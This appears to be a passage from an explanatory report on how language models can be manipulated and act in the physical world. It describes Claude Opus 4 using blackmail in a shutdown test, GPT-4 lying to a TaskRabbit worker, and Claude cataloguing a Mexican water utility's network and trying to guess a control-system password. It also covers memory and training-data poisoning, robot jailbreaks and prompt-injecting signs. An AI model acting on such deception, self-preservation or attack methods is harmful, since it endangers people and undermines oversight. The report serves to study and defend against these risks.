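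All the senders were legitimate businesses, and some used a free software package made for the purpose. Microsoft found that the effect varied between chatbots and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. It described how biased advice on health or money could hurt someone but did not report a victim, so these cases count as attempts.

Defences that act when a chatbot stores a memory vary in how well they work. Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-5.4 not to form memories from outside content, but it still stored 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. An automatically refined version of the instruction cut this to zero. On Kimi K2.6, the refined instruction cut the rate to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to that instruction raised it to 64.6%.

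### An invented example: the water heater

A false memory can also be an ordinary factual error that contains no instruction. The following case is invented, and none of the memory experiments described so far involved physical equipment.

1. Someone publishes a maintenance page for a common water heater. It gives the highest safe setting as 75 °C, while the manufacturer's manual gives 60 °C.
2. A user asks an assistant how to look after the heater. The assistant reads the page, answers, and saves a note: "Heater's safe maximum is 75 °C."
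3. Three months later the user complains that the shower is lukewarm and asks the assistant to turn the heater up as far as is safe.
4. The software retrieves the note, and the assistant sends the heater a tool call with the value 75.
5. Water hot enough to burn skin in about a second reaches the tap.

A filter for prompt injection would probably miss the page, because it contains a wrong number but no command. Checking the action against the request would also miss the error, since the user asked for the highest safe setting.

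Several other checks could catch it. The memory system could save the source and date with each note, and the assistant could look up the manufacturer's manual before it changes a setting that can injure someone. A confirmation message would help if it showed the number and its source, but "Turn up the heater?" would not. The user could also find the note in advance, because most assistants, Microsoft points out, let people view and delete stored memories. Few users would recognise 75 as wrong, though.

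The most dependable checks don't rely on the model. The software that carries out the tool call can reject any value above 60 °C, and a mixing valve can add cold water before the tap to limit the temperature there. A safety cut-out may not help, because an interlock protects only against the danger its designers had in mind. A cut-out that trips at 85 °C to stop the tank from boiling will still allow 75 °C.

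### What 250 planted documents can do

A web page can also have an effect after a conversation ends if it becomes part of the training data for a future model. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that data, which would be impractical for large models because they are trained on so much text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They trained 72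 models in total, including repeat runs and some runs with different amounts of clean text.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. The model was meant to write gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the writing was visibly worse.

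The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen, almost regardless of how much clean text surrounded them.

It may take more than 250 web pages to plant a behaviour more complex than gibberish in a chatbot. Gibberish is easy to plant, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier research had found it harder to plant insecure code or to get past a model's safety training. A backdoor that made an agent send a dangerous command to one type of heater would be more complex still, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether complex behaviours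 need more documents.

They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. It is unclear whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

In another experiment, the team planted a more serious behaviour, making a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But the team put these examples in the fine-tuning data, which is used in a smaller round of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A stranger can't normally reach that data by publishing a web page.

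For an attacker on the open web, writing 250 documents is easier than getting them past the developer's filters and into its training data, then getting the trigger in front of the model. Web access makes the last step easier because the attacker can put the trigger on a page. Anthropic gives the example of a website that makes chatbots unusable whenever they retrieve its text.

### Whether stories about AI shape its behaviour

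Ordinary writing about AI might affect a model's behaviour even when nobody intends it to. The best-known case is a 2025 Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 read in a fictional company's email that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In some versions of the test, it resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The executive did not exist, so no one was harmed.

According to Palat, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic wrote on X in 2026 that it believed the original source of the threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In a more careful technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the training had mostly failed to correct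 it. Nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of conversations without tools, so in an unfamiliar agent task the model fell back on patterns from its original training text.

Three results support this explanation. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of the safety training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests this training was not the cause. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. And when the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's principles, mixed with fictional stories about well-behaved AI, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

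This is fairly good evidence that the behaviour came from the original training text and that stories can change it. The evidence that stories about evil AI caused it is much weaker. The account doesn't describe any experiment in which Anthropic removed such stories and retrained the model. A model could also learn blackmail from thrillers and news reports about people, and an inbox that contains both a shutdown notice and a secret affair strongly suggests that plot. The success of good stories doesn't identify the cause either, because training on conversations in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas also worked, cutting misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%.

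Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios, which partly explains their results. Later models did not get this training, so their scores are more informative.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to running the missing experiment. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. The models chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios. Those trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, adding stories and articles about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, and adding ones about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

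The harmful effect did not appear in every test. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the model trained on extra text about bad AI and the ordinary model both chose the bad action 40% of the time. After the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the model with the extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The filter had also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the drop to 31% can't be attributed to removing hostile stories alone. The study also tested small models on multiple-choice questions, not agents with tools.

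The added text made up about 1% of the training data, or 5.5 billion tokens, roughly 13,000 times as much as in the 250 poisoned documents. Tice and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount that would work, but a stranger with a few hundred web pages seems far more likely to plant a narrow trigger than to change a model's general character.

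## What can a chatbot do through robots, laboratories and hired people?

Controlling a boiler or a window takes one short command, but running an experiment, steering a vehicle or staffing a shop takes many steps. Language models have done parts of each, including designing experiments that machines carried out, directing robots and recruiting workers online. In most of these cases people still did much of the work, which some of the publicity left out.

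### From a web search to a chemical reaction

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, April 2023) described a system at Carnegie Mellon University that used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, December 2023) gave a fuller account of the system, by then named Coscientist.

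The user gives Coscientist a task in ordinary words. Its central model, the Planner, then has four commands available: search the web, search equipment manuals, run a calculation in the programming language Python, and run an experiment. This is the usual tool-call loop, with a laboratory robot as one of the tools.

The robot in the main experiment was a liquid handler, which moves small measured volumes between the wells of plastic plates. The researchers asked for two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, known as the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, and supplied a plate of possible ingredients. Coscientist then worked through these steps:

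1. It searched the web for the two reactions and their usual conditions. About half the time it ended up on Wikipedia.
2. It chose the ingredients for each reaction from the plate.
3. It calculated the volumes.
4. It wrote a program for the robot, including a heating and shaking unit that had come out after GPT-4's training data ended.
5. The program used a wrong name for one of the unit's functions, so Coscientist looked in a stored copy of the manual and corrected it.
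6. The robot ran the corrected program. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

Steps 4 and 5 are the most relevant to web access. The model looked up the instructions for a piece of equipment that it could not have read about in training, and then operated it. Searching also helped with the chemistry, but not always. When Boiko and colleagues asked several models for procedures to make seven common compounds, GPT-4 with web search got the maximum score in every trial for four of them, and it was the only system to give an acceptable procedure for ibuprofen. On two simpler compounds, it did worse than some models without search.

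In the coupling experiment, people carried the plates between machines but made no decisions. In another test, the system had to work out which of three colours was in which well, and it needed a hint from people to think about how colours absorb light. Another experiment ran at a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers control over the internet. Coscientist's code was correct and the machine analysed a caffeine sample as asked, but it injected an air bubble along with the sample, which could not have been discovered from the code.

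### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

In the largest experiment of this kind so far, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They asked the model to make a protein more cheaply through cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of bacteria without the living cells. They chose a protein that glows green, which makes the output easy to measure.

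GPT-5 designed the experiments in batches. Each plate had 384 wells, enough to test 78 different mixtures four times each, along with the controls. Software checked the designs, robots dispensed the ingredients, and the mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours before an instrument measured the glow. GPT-5 then analysed the data and designed the next batch. Over six rounds the laboratory ran 480 of GPT-5's plates, containing 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in six months.

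The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by another research group. Its yield per litre was 27% higher. The $698 was calculated from the other group's published figures, not from a side-by-side test. The $422 comes from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand. They used small tubes because reactions get more oxygen in tubes than in plates.

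It is hard to say how much web access contributed. GPT-5 had no internet connection in the first three rounds. Before the fourth, the researchers gave it a browser, a computer, data analysis software, more detailed measurements and another group's paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasizes these additions, but Smith and colleagues had also improved the DNA and the cell extract at about the same time, and they credit the combination. They did no run with everything except the browser, which would have separated the effects. GPT-5 had also suggested several useful ingredients before it saw the paper, including some used in that group's cheaper recipe.

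GPT-5 had less control over the laboratory than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that moved the robots, and GPT-5 could only fill in a form specifying which ingredients went into each well and in what amounts. Software rejected any form that broke its rules, which happened so often that the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed. Staff prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded them, and bought the new ones that GPT-5 proposed.

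Two flawed designs out of 480 still got past the checks. In one, GPT-5 made room for more ingredients by overriding the required volume of a basic solution, which overfilled the wells. The checking software had no rule against this, so the team added one. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. The only damage in each case was a wasted plate.

It is also unclear how well the result extends to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the improved recipes on twelve others, and it produced detectable amounts of nine. OpenAI lists the reliance on one protein and the need for human oversight among the limitations. Chemistry looks similar. According to *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2026 review, most work that applies language models to catalysts still consists of proofs of concept with substantial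 human oversight.

### Robots that can be talked into it

A robot that moves among people can injure them directly, whereas a laboratory robot handles small volumes of liquid on a bench. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested whether a jailbreak could produce harmful movement as well as harmful text. Their program, RoboPAIR, automatically rewords a request until the robot's language model complies or ten rounds have passed.

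The researchers tried it on three systems. They tested Dolphins, a self-driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, only on seven short street videos, with no car involved. It produced plans for dangerous driving, such as going through a stop sign or hitting pedestrians on a crossing. The other two systems were physical robots. The researchers used GPT-4o to plan the actions of the Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics. The Go2, a commercial robot dog from Unitree Robotics, ran on GPT-3.5. Tasks included covert surveillance, identifying weapons, detonating a bomb and colliding with people. One request was for a robot with a bomb on its back to walk forward one metre and sit down.

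The models refused when the researchers asked directly. RoboPAIR often had a 100% success rate, and several older jailbreak methods did about as well. The Go2 result matters most for real use, because the attackers had no inside knowledge of the robot and could only speak to it. Robey and colleagues describe it as the first successful jailbreak of a robot already on the market.

These were staged tests of models that developers have since replaced several times, so the rates are weak evidence about a robot with a 2026 model. A successful jailbreak of a robot still has to produce commands that the particular machine can carry out in its surroundings. The usual methods often produce an essay about the harmful act, or a call to a function that the robot does not have. This makes the attack harder, but a jailbroken chatbot with a list of the robot's functions in its context has the information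 it needs to write working commands.

### Signs, sounds and false readings

A sign in front of a robot's camera can carry a prompt injection, so an attacker may not need to talk to the robot. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports on experiments with such signs by Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and their colleagues. The researchers had a generative model refine the wording of each sign, then adjusted its colour, size and position. The wording mattered most, and the signs worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of English and Spanish.

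| Task | Highest success rate | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| A drone follows an object from the air | 95.5% | Simulator |
| A car drives itself | 81.8% | Photographs of real roads |
| A drone chooses where to land | 68.1% | Simulator |

The misled systems selected unsuitable landing places or actions that would crash them into another vehicle. The team also printed signs and put them in a university corridor, where they overrode the navigation of a small robotic car. This was the only part of the study in which a physical vehicle moved, and it showed that the attack still works with real lighting and a real camera. The models were GPT-4o and InternVL, which are general-purpose models rather than commercial robotaxi software, so the 81.8% is not an estimate for cars on the road.

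Attackers can use other sensors in a similar way whenever the readings end up as text in the model's context. In 2026, researchers tested three types of injection on a robot-control system: words placed in front of the camera, speech transcribed by software, and false obstacle data inserted among the robot's own readings. Across the five language models they used, size was a poor guide to resistance. Every type of injection worked in every run on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and on the smallest model, which had about 4 billion. Another Llama model, with 8 billion, never followed a direct order to override its instructions.

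The attack using false obstacle data succeeded every time on the largest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It is also the hardest of the three attacks to train a model to resist, because a fake reading contains no suspicious command and the model responds as it should to a real obstacle. But an attacker has to alter the data that the robot's software passes to the model, which is much harder than holding up a sign. A filter designed for these attacks stopped all the known patterns but let through about 10% of the disguised ones.

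Making a model more careful can create a new weakness. In another set of experiments, researchers fed phrases of one to five tokens that sounded like safety warnings into a robot's audio channel. The robot's model treated them as real alerts and stopped work, as its developers had trained it to do. The attack required no jailbreak or forbidden request.

The researchers tried to fix this by adding instructions to the model, testing seven versions on four models. The instructions that best suppressed false alarms tended to make the robot worse at reacting to real hazards. Instead of stopping, some robots got stuck acknowledging the warning over and over, or raised false alerts themselves. A robot that stops for no reason is usually safer than one that moves when it shouldn't, though not if it blocks a doorway during a fire. The more promising fix is to change the system so that strangers' shouts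 don't go straight to the part that decides whether to move.

### Why refusing harmful text is not enough

Chatbots are trained to recognise and refuse harmful requests, and a request for weapon instructions is harmful wherever someone types it. Whether a movement command is harmful depends on the robot's surroundings and what it is carrying. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of attacks and defences by Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a command to move forward, which is fine in open space but could be catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The same applies to Robey's bomb request, because walking a metre and sitting down is routine for a robot dog. To refuse the request for the right reason, the model needs information about what is on the robot's back, and an attacker can leave that out.

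A second problem is that some models refuse a request in words but still write the commands for it. Refusing in words is enough when a chatbot's only output is text, but a robot's software runs the commands despite the refusal. A developer who read only the replies would record this as a successful refusal.

Huang and colleagues report that a robot may behave differently when asked to "grab" a ball from a table than when asked to "pick up" the ball, while chat models mostly cope well with such changes in wording. A robot that refuses a request in testing may therefore carry out the same request when it is worded differently.

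The best measurements come from a simulated hospital. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models control of a robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and various medical devices. The robot had 11 skills, such as going to a place or picking up an object. Each model received 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, and another model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

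On average, the models broke them 54.4% of the time. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Among the downloadable models, larger and newer ones did better. Extra training on medicine made no significant difference overall, and a safety reminder in the prompt helped the worst models only a little.

The models were better at refusing openly destructive orders than harmful orders that sounded like part of the job. For example, one told the robot to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately. This is harmful because nobody with the authority to change the setting has asked for it, but the order sounds urgent and kind, and its wording doesn't show that it is unauthorized.

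The test was a simulation with no physical robot, and it assumed that every command would work. Nakao and Takemoto also switched off extended reasoning wherever they could to make the models easier to compare. The leading models usually run with it on, which might make them refuse more often. Even so, 23.7% is far too high for a machine that can reach a ventilator.

### The worker who asked whether it was a robot

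A chatbot with no robot can ask a person to do physical tasks for it. The best-known early example comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was testing whether the model could act on its own and had it try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The model wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, and asked for help.

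The worker wondered whether the customer was a robot. The researchers had asked the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The model told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker then solved the puzzle.

Retellings often leave out how much people helped. GPT-4 had no browser in this test, so a researcher carried out its steps on the website. A researcher also suggested using TaskRabbit. But nobody told the model to lie to the worker. The test is good evidence that a model could mislead a stranger to finish a task in 2023, but weak evidence that it could have found and hired one unaided. Boiko and colleagues cited the center's testing as a sign that GPT-4 could act in the physical world. That is a generous reading of this case, because the only physical action was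 a person clicking on pictures.

### Marketplaces where software hires people

By 2026 an agent could hire people without a researcher operating the website for it. RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for agents, opened that February. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), an agent can connect to it with ordinary tool calls, search for workers by skill, location and price, and book one or post a public listing. The site holds the payment until the task is done.

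In *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles and tells visitors that "AI agents can now hire people in the real world". This is technically possible, and two studies of the site's listings help to show how often it happens.

Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 listings on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through the site's channels for software, and the rest through the ordinary web page. A person can also use the software channels, so those 99 listings did not necessarily come from agents acting alone. But the most active account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them, which is hard to do by hand. The share of listings from the software channels dropped to 24.3% after the first week.

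*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set of 779 listings from 31 May. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The two studies measured different things, so these figures don't show that the share of listings from agents has fallen steeply since February. In February the site had labelled 300 of the 303 listings as not coming from an agent, including all 99 that came through software. The labels are therefore poor evidence of who posted a listing, and workers can't rely on them either. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

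About half of the listings in May (48.5%) required action in the physical world. Many others were for social media posts, research or software testing. To prove they had done the job, workers had to provide a photo in 37.1% of the listings and something that identified them in 30.9%.

Workers did far fewer jobs than were advertised. Mehta and Deshkumar give two inconsistent totals, but by either one, workers had filled less than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. By the end of May, the posters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker, so that status is weak evidence that a job was done. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent in a screenshot, but was neither accepted nor paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) describes a similar experience.

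The jobs people are known to have done are small. In October, someone was paid $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The customer was in fact an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Pérez Colomé found no explanation of what it was for.

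Some of the listings posted through software were more ambitious. One was for delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another was for photographs of a glacier with the location recorded in the file. Seven more called for workers to phone an organisation and send the answers to an address where a program would collect them. Mehta and Deshkumar also found a listing for someone to track down a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face. The study does not establish that anyone carried out these tasks.

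An attacker who plants instructions on a web page could in principle hijack an agent and have it post a job on a site for hiring people. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this as a theoretical risk and saw no sign of it in their data. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer who signed up as a worker to see the site notes that the agent usually works for a company or developer who connected it.

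### Shops with an agent in charge

Andon Labs has tried having an AI agent manage employees, which is harder than hiring someone for a single errand. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, with an agent named Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also chose the products and set the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna ordered too many candles, and KTVU reports that it also had problems with the staff's schedules.

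People did all the physical work and handled the tasks that required a legal person. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. The founders told ABC News that they signed the lease, in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs employs the two full-time workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. At the company's café, an agent posted the job advertisements, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

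The lease and employment contracts for Andon Market belong to people and their company, so an AI agent can't own the shop in the sense its website claims. The website describes the shop as the city's "first AI-owned boutique" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner". But a language model's decisions did lead to real purchases and hiring. The surplus candles arrived, and two people got jobs.

RentAHuman runs similar experiments. The company's profile at the startup investor Y Combinator lists "an AI-managed laundromat" among its current deployments, which it uses to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures.

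### How the three routes compare

| | Laboratories | Robots | Hired people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | An account with an automated laboratory, then mainly ingredients and supplies | A robot that someone has already connected to a model; each further command costs almost nothing | A median of $25 per worker in the February listings |
| **Speed** | About 20 hours for one of GPT-5's reactions, and months for a project | Seconds | Minutes or hours once someone accepts, which often never happens |
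| **Reversibility** | Staff can throw away a failed plate | A robot can stop, but nobody can undo a collision | A sign comes down again; a delivery or a photograph of someone's home is harder to take back |
| **Who can refuse** | Checking software, the laboratory's staff and its suppliers | The model, and any speed limit or emergency stop that works without it | The website and the worker |

Hiring people is the easiest route for a chatbot with only web access to attempt. It requires a payment method but no special equipment, and people can do things that no connected machine can. Hiring is also unreliable, as the unfilled places on RentAHuman show. Few chatbots can reach a robot, but those that can don't need anyone's agreement to use it, and a person may not have time to intervene between the command and the movement.

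Laboratories currently have the most checks. A design has to fit the form, and then someone has to load the ingredients. Boiko and colleagues considered monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines merely connected to a network, because the operator can screen customers' requests. These checks depend on how companies such as Ginkgo run their laboratories, so a private owner of the same equipment could omit them.

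Unlike software, a hired person can refuse a job for reasons no programmer thought of, but this safeguard depends on what the person knows. Workers on RentAHuman see a description of the task but not its purpose. A request to photograph a back entrance could come from a delivery company or a burglar, and a customer who splits a plan into several errands can give each worker a piece that looks harmless. The website's operators can spot this more easily because they can see all the listings from one account. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They tested the rules on the same listings they had already studied, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once posters learned which words to avoid.

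## Could a chatbot reach pumps, valves and power plants from the web?

A chatbot with web access could reach some industrial equipment directly, because some owners have left the controls open to the internet. To reach most plants, it would have to break into the company's office network and cross from there to the machines. A model has made that crossing in a simulation. In the best-documented real attempt, at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, attackers used Claude, which found an industrial system but could not log in to it.

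### How offices and plants connect

Information technology (IT) handles a company's data, such as emails, bills and staff records, while operational technology (OT) runs its machines. Much of the OT work is done by programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment. A controller at a waterworks might start a pump when the water in a tank falls below two metres and stop it at four. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, describes these controllers as ubiquitous and says they operate equipment such as electrical breakers and gas valves.

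For decades, many control systems had no link to any other network. Companies then added links so that managers could see production figures, engineers could check a pumping station without driving to it, and equipment makers could do maintenance remotely. A careful company puts a buffer zone between its office network and its control network. Servers in the buffer zone pass data across, and staff who need to reach the control network must first log in to one closely guarded machine.

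| Layer, from the outside in | What it contains | What an intruder could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Email, billing, staff files | Steal or lock data, and look for a way further in |
| Buffer zone | Servers that pass plant data to the office, and the guarded login machine | Read plant data and, with the right password, continue to the control side |
| Control room | Operators' screens and the software behind them | Send the commands that an operator could send |
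| Controllers | The programs that run each pump or breaker | Change how the equipment responds to its sensors |
| Equipment | Pumps, valves, turbines and their mechanical safeguards | Nothing directly over a network |

Real plants are often messier than this. Old equipment may not support modern security software, and many companies lack a complete list of what is on their control networks. A shortcut set up for one contractor can stay in place for years.

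### Controllers on the open internet

Some equipment has none of these layers in front of it. A small water company may have pumping stations many miles apart and no security staff, so an installer fits a modem and leaves the controller's login page reachable from anywhere. A chatbot that operates a browser can open that page like any other.

In November 2023, hackers whom American agencies linked to Iran took over a controller that helped regulate water pressure at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The agencies thought the hackers had probably got in because the device was exposed to the internet and had poor password security. The hackers put a political message on its screen. An alarm went off, staff switched to manual operation, and customers kept their water. No AI is known to have been involved, but the case shows that reaching a controller can take little skill and may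 have little effect.

One reason is that an intruder has to understand the process. A controller may hold hundreds of numbers, and the number 40 could be a pressure, a temperature or the percentage by which a valve is open. Someone who changes values at random is more likely to stop a pump than to wreck it. Interlocks can also counteract a dangerous command, for example by opening a relief valve when the pressure gets too high. Finally, operators can notice a problem and run the equipment by hand.

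A large power station usually has engineers on duty around the clock, while a rural pumping station may have nobody there for days. The sites that are easiest to reach from the web may also have the fewest people watching them, although they tend to serve fewer customers.

### What it took to cut the power in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies in Ukraine, in the first known blackout caused by a cyberattack. Investigators later reconstructed how they did it:

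1. Months earlier, the attackers had sent employees emails with infected Microsoft Office documents, which got them into the office networks.
2. They explored those networks and collected passwords, including ones that staff used to log in to the control systems remotely.
3. They learned to use the control software, which differed between the three companies, and prepared an attack on the devices that relay commands to substations.
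4. On the day, they took over the operators' controls and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Some operators watched the cursor move across their own screens.
5. They disabled the relaying devices so that operators could not simply close the breakers again, wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with calls.

Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power was back within about six hours. The control centres took much longer to recover.

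The attackers needed more than half a year to cause a blackout of a few hours. They spent most of that time on steps 1 to 3, which are ordinary office hacking followed by study. The physical step was simple because the control software is designed to open breakers. Later attacks on Ukraine's grid had a similar structure. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes a test plant for security research, with a scenario based on the 2016 and 2022 attacks. The intruder starts with a deceptive email, moves through the office network to the buffer zone using stolen passwords, and only then identifies and disrupts the industrial equipment.

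Destroying equipment is harder than switching it off. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2009, also attacked programmable logic controllers, a researcher told AFCEA. Its makers had to know how that plant was laid out and how fast its centrifuges could safely spin, and they had to hide the malware's changes from the operators.

An attacker can sometimes stop physical operations without touching the operational technology (OT) that controls them. In May 2021, criminals locked computers on the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and some petrol stations ran out of fuel. A model that can only attack office networks could therefore cause physical disruption if the owner shuts down operations in response.

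### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. Gambit Security recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the part about a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos published its full report on 6 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

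Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the attacker divided the work between two commercial AI products, based on more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and produced structured reports in Spanish. Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all based on publicly known methods. Claude also wrote software for controlling the hacked computers remotely, which went from basic to professional in two days.

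The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. What happened next is the reason the case matters here:

1. While cataloguing the network, Claude came across a server with software that links the plant's control systems to the office. Staff could monitor and control industrial equipment through its web page.
2. Nobody had asked Claude to look for industrial systems, and the attacker had shown no interest in them or knowledge of them. Claude nevertheless recognised what the server was for and rated it a valuable target.
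3. It noticed that a single password protected the page.
4. It studied the manufacturer's documentation and made lists of likely passwords.
5. It ran a large automated series of login attempts. All of them failed.

Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had got into the operational technology (OT). The data theft caused digital harm, but the attack on the industrial system was only an attempt and caused no known physical harm.

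A person chose the victims and gave Claude its task inside a network that was already compromised, so Claude did not reach the waterworks from the web by itself. But the attacker did not need to know that the server existed, or why it was worth attacking. In Ukraine, people with a specific interest in the grid had to work that out themselves. If an attacker breaks into a utility for its customer records, a chatbot may now point out the control systems as well.

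Dragos concluded that current models provided no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but made these systems more visible to people already inside the office network. It also reported that Claude identified the server within hours of gaining access, and that this typically takes much longer by hand. That difference is plausible, but Dragos gives no timed comparison with a human attacker.

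Dragos sells monitoring products and services for industrial networks, so it benefits when utilities worry about attacks on them. This makes its first conclusion more credible, because the company had a reason to exaggerate what the AI could do. Its advice deserves more caution. Dragos argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities also need to detect intruders and respond to them. That may well be right, and detection might have exposed the attacker in the office network much earlier. However, a preventive measure did work at the last step in Monterrey, where Claude could not guess the password.

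### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. Two of them became its standard tests. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in seven steps according to The Decoder.

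At first no model could complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had failed on it, although it was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck on the IT sections, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with control systems. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed in the same way soon afterwards.

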